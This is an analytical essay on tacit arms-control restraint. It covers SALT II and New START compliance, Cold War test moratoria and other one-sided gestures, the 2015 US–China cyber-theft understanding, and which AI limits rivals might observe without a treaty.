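As a substitute for the SALT II limits, the Reagan administration pledged not to deploy more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, or more ballistic missile warheads. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that the Soviet Union had more of those warheads, so the United States could still add some. The pledge did not cover bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft, in which the United States had a large lead. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that the Soviet response was negative. A government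 that writes its own limit can leave out the weapons in which it is ahead, which gives its rival little reason to accept the limit as fair.

### How much did the limits restrain?

SALT II left both sides room to expand their arsenals. In 1979 the United States had about 1,050 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union about 750, while the treaty allowed each side 1,200. By May 1986, according to Reagan, the Soviet Union was within a few launchers of that limit, and its missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since the signing. In a letter to Congress three weeks later, he gave the starting figure as about 5,000. Either way, the Soviet Union added at least 2,000 missile warheads while the launcher limits held. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) estimates that the United States also added about 2,000 nuclear warheads.

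A cap on AI chips could have a similar weakness, because developers may learn to get more from each chip.

The limits affected which weapons the two sides kept. Even Poindexter, who accused Moscow of major violations, told Reagan that the Soviets were still dismantling multiple-warhead missiles as they deployed new ones. Moscow claimed to have dismantled 93 long-range weapons to stay within the treaty, compared with 16 on the American side, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II*. Reagan asked in 1985 why the Soviets had dismantled 755 systems and the United States only 294. Vessey answered that many of the Soviet weapons were much older and carried single warheads, so the totals exaggerate how much military power Moscow gave up.

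Americans disagreed about whether this record justified keeping the limits. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union could expand faster without them because it had active missile production lines and no Congress to restrain it. The Center for Defense Information, a research group, estimated that without limits Moscow could add 4,000 more warheads than the United States by 1990. Supporters also said that lifting SALT II's limit of ten warheads on each large Soviet SS-18 missile could let the Soviets add more than 6,000. Holmes argued that Moscow would have no reason to stop cheating if the United States kept complying while Moscow did not. He expected compliance to require the United States to give up between 1,320 and 2,240 missile warheads by 1991.

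Both sides may have exaggerated how much the limits mattered. Reagan wrote in a June 1986 letter that without SALT II the Soviets would not necessarily expand their forces much further, because they already had more than enough for their military needs. The United States had planned its 1986 retirements anyway. The 1985 trade is somewhat better evidence of restraint, since several officials wanted to keep the *Sam Rayburn* in reserve. SALT II probably prevented some deployments and made both arsenals more predictable, but it did not stop the build-up.

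### New START without the treaty

The United States and Russia faced a similar choice when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to these limits if Washington did the same. Trump did not accept the offer and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. He also wanted China to take part, but Beijing refused.

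Russia's foreign ministry first said that Russia was no longer bound by New START. A week later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to The Moscow Times (2026). He added that Washington seemed in no hurry to exceed them. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

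Those six months passed without progress. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026).

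Outsiders cannot easily tell whether both countries have stayed within the limits. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, which ended its exchanges of data with the United States. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but they cannot easily tell how many warheads each missile carries. An American official said in February that the United States was prepared to expand its forces "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. The remark does not show that the United States had already done so.

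The present arrangement is weaker than the one in the 1980s. Carter and Reagan both publicly promised to observe SALT II if Moscow did too, whereas Trump has made no such promise on New START. Under SALT II, the United States also had to cut up submarines, and the Soviets could see it doing so. Today the United States and Russia can each stay within the New START limits by not adding weapons, so neither can easily tell whether the other is holding back or has not yet started a build-up.

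## When were one-sided gestures returned, and when were they exploited?

SALT II gave both governments a negotiated text to follow, but sometimes a government has taken a step alone and waited to see what its rival would do. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this into a method called GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". He had already explained the idea to a student disarmament group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He argued that because the great powers answered each other's military moves so reliably, they might answer reassuring ones too.

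A government following GRIT picks a small step that leaves it able to retaliate if attacked. It announces the step in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites a response without demanding a particular one. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the government keeps taking steps of about the same risk for a considerable time. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) adds that the steps should be easy to verify and should vary in kind and place.

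GRIT is more patient than tit for tat. That patience may overcome a rival's suspicion, but a rival that only wants an advantage can accept one small concession after another and give nothing back. Most experiments with GRIT took place in psychology laboratories. These cases, most of them not designed with GRIT in mind, show what happened when governments took such steps with real weapons:

| First step | Response | How the rival could check | Outcome |
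|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pause in nuclear tests, March 1958 | American and British pause that autumn | Seismometers, which could miss small underground tests | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
| American pause in atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Soviet promise to stop building strategic bombers | Radioactive debris from any atmospheric test | A partial test ban treaty in August 1963 |
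| Soviet pause in all tests, August 1985 | None from the US government | Seismometers, some of them run by Americans in Kazakhstan | The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 |
| Soviet pause in all tests, October 1991 | American pause in 1992, Chinese pause in 1996 | A worldwide monitoring network | Officially still in place, but under strain |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet signature of a ban, then a secret build-up | No inspections | Russia admitted the breach in 1992 |
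| American withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Similar Soviet and Russian pledges | No agreed way to count warheads | Large reductions, but disputes about compliance |

### A pause with preparations behind it

The Soviet Union announced its 1958 testing pause just after finishing a series of tests and just before the Americans began one. Eisenhower was annoyed by the timing but interested in the offer. He enlarged the American series so that the laboratories could collect more data first, then offered to stop at the end of October. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, reports that the Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, which Eisenhower disregarded.

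American scientists had expected seismometers to expose most cheating. But the last American tests before the pause suggested that the smallest underground explosion monitors could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons (equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT), not 5 as the scientists had thought. Washington therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, but by June 1961 Khrushchev would accept no more than three a year.

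The agreed pause ran out at the end of 1959, but neither side resumed full-scale testing. Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to test but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would hold back as long as the Western powers did. Eisenhower had approved tiny experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks these violated at least the spirit of the pause.

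By 1961 some American officials feared that the Soviets were testing nuclear weapons in secret. Intelligence agencies thought this unlikely, because exposure would damage Moscow politically. Moscow broke the pause openly, announcing on 30 August that it would resume testing and doing so two days later. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American documents, records an official's estimate that the Soviets had been organising the tests since the spring and designing the weapons since 1958. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviets, but its hurried tests had little scientific value. The pause had stopped the explosions, which both sides could see, but not the preparations, so the side that prepared in secret had an advantage when the pause ended.

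### Kennedy's speech and the partial test ban

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

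Osgood considered this the only real trial of GRIT, and a success. But Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reports that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of the method at the time and said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Neither side gave up much. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and the Soviet Union was coming to rely more on missiles than on bombers. Both could still test underground, where verification was hardest, and did so for decades.

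The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the exchange stalled that autumn partly because it had worked too well. The Soviets began to propose their own steps, which Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the improved mood, but it feared losing control of the process. West Germany also objected to further accommodation, and an American election was approaching.

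### Eighteen months without an answer

Mikhail Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice more closely than Kennedy had. In July 1985 he announced that Soviet tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the pause several times, although the Americans carried out more than twenty tests while it lasted. In 1986 he let scientists from a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

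The Reagan administration objected that the Soviets had just finished their own tests and that verification was inadequate. It also said that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev could do little about that last objection, because it applied whatever he did. Moscow found more sympathy in Congress, as it had with its 1983 pause in anti-satellite tests. The House of Representatives voted in 1986 to stop most American tests, but dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. The Soviet Union resumed testing the following February.

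Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests again in October 1991, and this time Congress responded with a 1992 law that paused American ones. By then the Cold War was over and the United States had less need for new warheads. That change probably explains the American response better than any difference between the two Soviet offers.

### Thirty years without a treaty in force

Russia conducted its last full-scale nuclear test in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996 (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). All three countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty now has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant, but it cannot enter into force until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

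The pause suits the United States, which has data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. China has more to gain from new tests because it has carried out only 45, about half of them in the atmosphere (OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). But open Chinese tests would give the United States a reason to resume as well.

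In October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests, and others thought he meant missile tests.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said Trump was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that had broken those countries' own pauses (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He alleged that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

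The public evidence does not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the test-ban treaty organisation's monitors recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons that the network can detect as an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large cavity in rock, can reduce its apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test could look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

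Zero is an easy limit to agree on without negotiating, but compliance near zero is hard to check. The treaty forbids experiments in which nuclear material sustains a chain reaction, however small the explosion, and permits those in which it does not, but the two can look alike from outside. An American test of the same kind would be reciprocity if China did cross that line, but if the signal was an earthquake, the test would be retaliation for a breach that never happened, the kind of error that tit for tat handles badly.

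*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any resumption of nuclear testing could trigger reciprocal tests. In September, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel, which it said would help it detect decoupled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (CNA, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Such visits might build trust, though they would not necessarily show what happened at China's test site in 2020.

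### The breach that nobody could hear

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did not make this conditional on Soviet behaviour. American officials doubted the weapons' military value, and the United States could threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision was therefore closer to a lack of interest in the weapons than to tacit restraint.

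In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet officials had not believed Nixon and assumed the American programme continued in secret. Nixon's gesture may have failed partly because Moscow could not easily check whether that programme had ended.

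Seismometers in other countries can detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but growing bacteria produces no such signal. It happens in tanks inside ordinary buildings, and the same equipment can make vaccines. A country can also grow a large stock from a small sample, so it does not need to keep many weapons ready. The convention allowed research for protection against disease and did not provide for inspections, so even a visitor who saw dangerous germs in a laboratory might not have known what they were for. Vaynman and Volpe see a similar problem with AI.

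In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

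Detection therefore took more than fifteen years. Earlier proof might not have helped much, because the United States had little wish to rebuild weapons it considered unnecessary. It could have imposed other penalties, but it had already given up the most direct way to reciprocate.

### Warheads that nobody counted

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. An attempted coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears that the Soviet government might lose control of its arsenal.

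Gorbachev replied to Bush's announcement eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads for tactical missiles, and to move ships' tactical weapons into central storage. Yeltsin confirmed and slightly expanded these pledges in January 1992. The exchange was less risky than it looked because Bush had consulted Gorbachev before the announcement. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calculates that the total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time.

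The pledges were political commitments, and Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as impossible to verify. Satellites can show that a missile unit has left its base, but they cannot count warheads inside a storage building. According to NTI, Moscow would have preferred a negotiated agreement but accepted the informal approach because it had long wanted American tactical weapons out of Europe.

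In 1996, as NATO prepared to expand eastwards, the Russian military proposed reversing the pledges if Russia needed to respond militarily. DiNanno claims that Russia failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range nuclear systems and instead modernised and expanded them. The claim of complete failure is hard to reconcile with public estimates, which put the Soviet tactical arsenal at well over 10,000 warheads in 1991 and Russia's at no more than about 2,000 today. Russia may still have broken particular pledges, and without agreed checks neither government can prove its case.

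### When a gesture worked

One-sided steps lasted longest when both sides' compliance was visible and the rival had its own reasons to stop. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests met both conditions. Gorbachev's first test pause was visible, but the United States wanted to keep testing. Biological weapons met neither condition, because the Soviet Union wanted them and could hide them. McDonnell's study of three early Cold War cases similarly finds that nuclear cooperation between rivals is more durable when neither worries about the other gaining an advantage, leaders think in years or decades, and cheating is hard to conceal.

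The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons does not fit this pattern, because it was among the deepest cuts even though neither side could count the other's warheads. Moscow most likely reciprocated because it also wanted to bring its scattered weapons under control as the Soviet Union fell apart. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev an opportunity to do something that already served Soviet interests, so this case is weak evidence that a gesture can persuade a rival that would rather keep its weapons.

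## What became of the 2015 US–China understanding on cyber theft?

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. This was a political commitment, not a treaty. It is the closest precedent for restraint on AI because it involved the same two powers and concerned activity inside computer networks, which satellites cannot observe.

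### What the promise covered

The promise protected trade secrets and other confidential business information. Each government also agreed to answer the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to report on its investigations, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Obama called the result a "common understanding" (Business Insurance, 2015).

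Whether a theft broke the promise depended on its purpose. Chinese hackers could steal an aircraft design to help their air force without breaking it, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer outsell Boeing. The promise also left both governments free to spy on each other's officials and to break into power or water networks in preparation for sabotage. Nor did it forbid another theft like the one Washington had discovered earlier in 2015, in which intruders whom American officials linked to China took records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel agency.

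This line suited the United States, which spies widely on foreign governments but says it does not steal secrets for American companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. China had never admitted to stealing commercial secrets and could make the promise without confessing, but if the American accusations were true, keeping it would require China to change its behaviour.

Washington had been pressing China for more than two years. In February 2013 a report by a private security company blamed a Chinese army unit for years of theft from companies. China's foreign ministry called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". The American campaign lost momentum when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the United States itself spied. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016),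 a study by the American security company FireEye, these were the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial cyber espionage.

In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over cyber attacks, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. Nine days before the understanding was announced, he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had an immediate reason to make the promise, because sanctions would have spoiled his first state visit to Washington. Obama left the threat of sanctions in place afterwards. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he said, with Xi standing beside him, according to Lincoln Daily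 News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

### A fall that began too early

The best public evidence about what happened next comes from FireEye's study of 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016. FireEye suspected that the 72 groups responsible were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Of these intrusions, 182 hit organisations in the United States and 80 hit those in 25 other countries.

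FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The chart shows the intrusions active in each month, so one that lasted several months presumably appears several times. That would explain how one month could include more than a quarter of the total.

The number of Chinese groups also seemed to fall. FireEye tracked about 60 to 70 in 2013, but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. This comparison may exaggerate the drop, because the later figure leaves out groups that attacked only other countries or only governments.

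The fall in Chinese cyberattacks began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the understanding. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Sanger (2016) reports in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with the conclusion of FireEye's study.

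Journalists drew different conclusions from the same study. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, said that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The Diplomat (2016) concluded from the figures that the agreement had had only a small effect. Both could be right, because China could have kept its promise even if the promise did little to change its behaviour.

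The study could not show that the promise was kept, because it counted break-ins, while the promise concerned what the hackers meant to do with the information. In the spring of 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. FireEye did not see them take any data. The hackers may have been preparing to steal commercial secrets or looking for something of military value, or they may have left with nothing.

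### Why did the intrusions fall?

The decline began more than a year before the understanding, so the understanding cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. American pressure fits the timing better, since the decline began within weeks of the Justice Department indicting the army officers in May 2014. The same pressure could have produced both the decline and the later promise. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the indictments and the threat of sanctions much more seriously than sceptics in the United States expected.

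Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, and at the end of 2015 he placed military hackers under a new body, the Strategic Support Force. That came too late to have started the decline in theft, but he had taken charge of a new central committee on internet security in February 2014. His anti-corruption campaign had begun even earlier and targeted officials who used state resources for their own ends. If some hackers had been stealing secrets for private clients, the campaign could have reduced theft without any decision to accommodate Washington, and that reduction would not count as tacit restraint.

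Later American charges give the reorganisation theory some support. The defendants in 2014 were army officers, whereas those in several 2018 cases allegedly worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Army hacking may have declined while the ministry took over some of the work. But prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so a change in defendants is weak evidence of a change in who was hacking.

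The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could see only what its customers' systems and its own investigations revealed. It described one group that switched to less detectable tools after a public report exposed its old ones. But it found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, which is evidence against both a general move to stealthier methods and the idea that one order from Beijing changed every group's conduct.

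Some groups turned to other countries. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, saw a burst of espionage against Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015. According to Baumgartner, one group had apparently ended a spree of attacks on the American energy sector and moved to diplomatic and government targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics (Gadgets 360, 2016). This could mean that Beijing was keeping its promise to Washington, or only that its priorities had changed.

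American pressure and Xi's reforms probably started the decline, and the understanding may have helped sustain it. The public evidence is too limited to say how much each contributed.

### From promise to indictment

The understanding survived the change of president in 2017. Donald Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity when they met at Mar-a-Lago that April, and ChinaFile's *Cyber Norms in U.S.-China Relations* (2017) predicted that it would continue the earlier discussions.

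Trade then became the larger dispute. In March 2018, after an investigation, the US Trade Representative accused China of acquiring American technology unfairly, partly through hacking, and Trump used the findings to justify tariffs. In an update that November, the Trade Representative said China "fundamentally has not altered" its conduct and that its cyber attacks were becoming more intense and sophisticated. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told American officials to read a government white paper on how firmly China protected intellectual property, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*.

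On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with belonging to the hacking group APT10. Prosecutors alleged that the group worked with the Ministry of State Security and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data between 2006 and 2018. It allegedly broke into companies that store and manage data for other businesses, which gave it access to clients in at least a dozen countries. The victims were in fields such as banking, medical equipment, mining and car manufacturing.

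Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment that China made" and that China might not intend to keep its promises. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said it also went against commitments China had made to Britain and the G20 in 2015 (The Jakarta Post, 2018). The journalist Eric Geller wrote that the 2015 agreement was "dead". China denied the allegations. The two defendants have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them.

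Rosenstein's argument shows how difficult the promise was to enforce. In his speech, published as the US Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* (2018), he inferred a commercial purpose partly from the victims' industries. Many of the companies that Chinese hackers had recently targeted worked in sectors that Beijing wanted to develop under its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan. This is reasonable evidence of motive, but the plan included fields such as aerospace and advanced computing, which also have military uses.

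### The hacking that nobody had promised to stop

The most serious American complaints since then concern activities that the 2015 promise did not cover. Since 2023, American officials have accused a group called Volt Typhoon of infiltrating American energy, water and communications networks for the Chinese state. It has caused no outages, but officials believe it is preparing to disrupt those systems in a future conflict. In 2024 they accused another group, Salt Typhoon, of breaking into telephone companies. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published in 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, that operation may have exposed nearly every American's phone data.

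| Alleged activity | Would it break the 2015 promise? |
|---|---|
| APT10's theft of business data | Yes, if a state agency supported it to help Chinese companies |
| Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone companies | No, if the purpose was ordinary espionage |
| Volt Typhoon's presence in power and water networks | No, because the promise did not cover preparation for sabotage |
| A Chinese company's copying of an American AI model | Only if copying counts as theft and the government knowingly supported it |

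Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are therefore poor evidence that China broke its word, although they did much to destroy the trust behind the understanding. They also show the weakness of a narrow limit, since China could have stopped stealing commercial secrets entirely and still have done what now worries American officials most.

Beijing denies responsibility for both groups. In 2024 a Chinese government agency that investigates computer viruses claimed that Washington had invented the Volt Typhoon story to discredit China. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous, but the American delegates took them as an indirect admission and a warning. If they were right, China was using the intrusions to deter the United States and had a reason to let Washington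 know about them.

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 it accused the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts American electronic spying, of hacking a university in Xi'an that does military research. In 2025 it accused the NSA of attacking the Asian Winter Games in Harbin and the centre that keeps China's official time. Outsiders have little evidence to check these charges against. Snowden's disclosures made them easier to believe, but espionage or preparation for sabotage would not break the 2015 promise.

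Trump came close to accepting the comparison in May 2026. When reporters asked whether cyber attacks had come up during his visit to Beijing, he said Xi had mentioned American attacks on China, then added, "You know, what they do, we do too." CSIS called this a significant concession. The remark was at least more candid than the usual American position, but it blurred the distinction the understanding had depended on, between acceptable spying and forbidden theft.

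### Why the limit was hard to enforce

Schelling's best examples of tacit limits, such as "no gas", forbid acts the other side can recognise, but whether a theft broke the cyber understanding depended on its motive. FireEye often found hackers taking data that could serve military, security or economic ends, such as navigation technology, and wrote that classifying these thefts with confidence required knowing how the thief used the data. In 2014 American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on military aircraft. FireEye called the case economic espionage, but the data would also have interested the Chinese air force.

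The words "knowingly support" created a similar problem. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it was often hard to tell how far the government directed them. Beijing could deny knowing about a theft, sometimes perhaps truthfully.

Investigators also took a long time to establish who was responsible. Prosecutors announced charges 39 months after the promise and said that APT10 had remained active into 2018. If the group stole secrets throughout that period, the detection lag was 39 months. With the payoffs used earlier (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1), the threat of retaliation after such a lag would still deter a government that valued outcomes a year away at least 81 per cent as much as present ones, and many governments might be that patient.

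That calculation assumes a punishment severe enough to make the cheat regret the breach, and the indictments were much milder. They named two people whom China was unlikely to hand over, and Beijing kept whatever the group had stolen. In the model, if the response cuts the cheat's payoff to 2.5 instead of 1, the required weight rises to about 93 per cent. If it leaves the cheat with 3 or more, no amount of patience makes keeping the promise worthwhile. Weak punishment may therefore have weakened the understanding more than slow attribution did.

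The United States also could not retaliate in kind. If the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb, the United States could test one too, but it could not steal commercial secrets for American companies without giving up the principle it was defending. It had to use sanctions, indictments or tariffs instead, which tied the understanding to the rest of the US–China relationship.

In return for its promise in 2015, China avoided sanctions and Xi had a successful visit. By 2018 Trump was imposing tariffs over a much longer list of complaints, and stopping the theft alone would not have removed the tariffs. Beijing therefore had less to gain from restraint, whether or not it had been practising any. The threat of American punishment later became less credible too. In December 2025, according to CSIS, the Trump administration paused plans to impose sanctions over Salt Typhoon because officials feared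 damaging a trade truce with China.

### AI enters the dispute

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first known espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work with little human direction, and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. The hackers used Anthropic's own model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into several. Their targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, so the list alone does not show whether they wanted commercial advantage. If AI lets a small team attack many organisations at once, the number of intrusions also becomes a poorer measure of a government's effort.

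The hackers in this case used an American company's model, so the company could watch how they used it. Such evidence may disappear if they switch to a model they run on their own computers. Governments are also finding attribution harder. CSIS reports that in April 2026 American and allied agencies warned that Chinese hackers had begun using large covert networks for their operations.

Three major American developers have also complained that Chinese developers copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build its own Kimi K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing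 from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identified the American model as Claude Fable 5. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

In the APT10 case, it was debatable whether the hackers had a commercial purpose. With Moonshot the commercial purpose would be obvious, but the accusation concerns a private company, and showing that Beijing knowingly supported it would take further evidence. The two governments would also have to agree that distillation is theft, a question they did not have to consider in 2015. A customer who uses a model's answers in ways the developer forbids may be breaking a contract, which is different from breaking into a computer and taking a file.

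### Is a new understanding likely?

In 2015 China was mainly promising to stop something that Washington disliked, but it now has more reason of its own to want limits on hacking. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Chinese officials at first treated the claims about it as hype or an excuse to restrict access. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, they then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. A contributor to that forum concluded that Beijing had a real incentive to support rules on misuse and on the escalation of cyber attacks.

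Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials reportedly planned to ask AI developers in both countries to police themselves and share information that could stop AI-directed attacks from spreading. China wanted to discuss American export controls on chips. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) noted that these accounts relied on anonymous sources. Neither government would have to give up its own hacking to cooperate against attacks by criminals or runaway AI systems, so such an arrangement would be easier to accept but also less like restraint.

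The summit produced no new promise on cyber theft. Besides the AI incident channel, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, after another meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not stop intelligence agencies from using AI for espionage, or either military from preparing cyber attacks as long as people take part in the decisions.

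## Which limits on AI could both sides recognise without writing them down?

The 2015 promise on cyber theft was hard to enforce because the same intrusion could keep or break it, depending on what the thief wanted. If the United States and China are to settle on a limit on AI without negotiating, it will need a clearer edge. Each side would also have to notice a breach, both would have to lose something when either crossed the line, and keeping to it could not cost too much. Six possible limits differ widely on these tests:

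| Limit | Is the line sharp? | Would a breach show? | Do both lose if one side crosses it? | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human makes any decision to use nuclear weapons | Fairly | Probably not before a crisis | Yes | Very low |
| Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | No | Rarely | Yes, if it leads to accidental war | Low for now |
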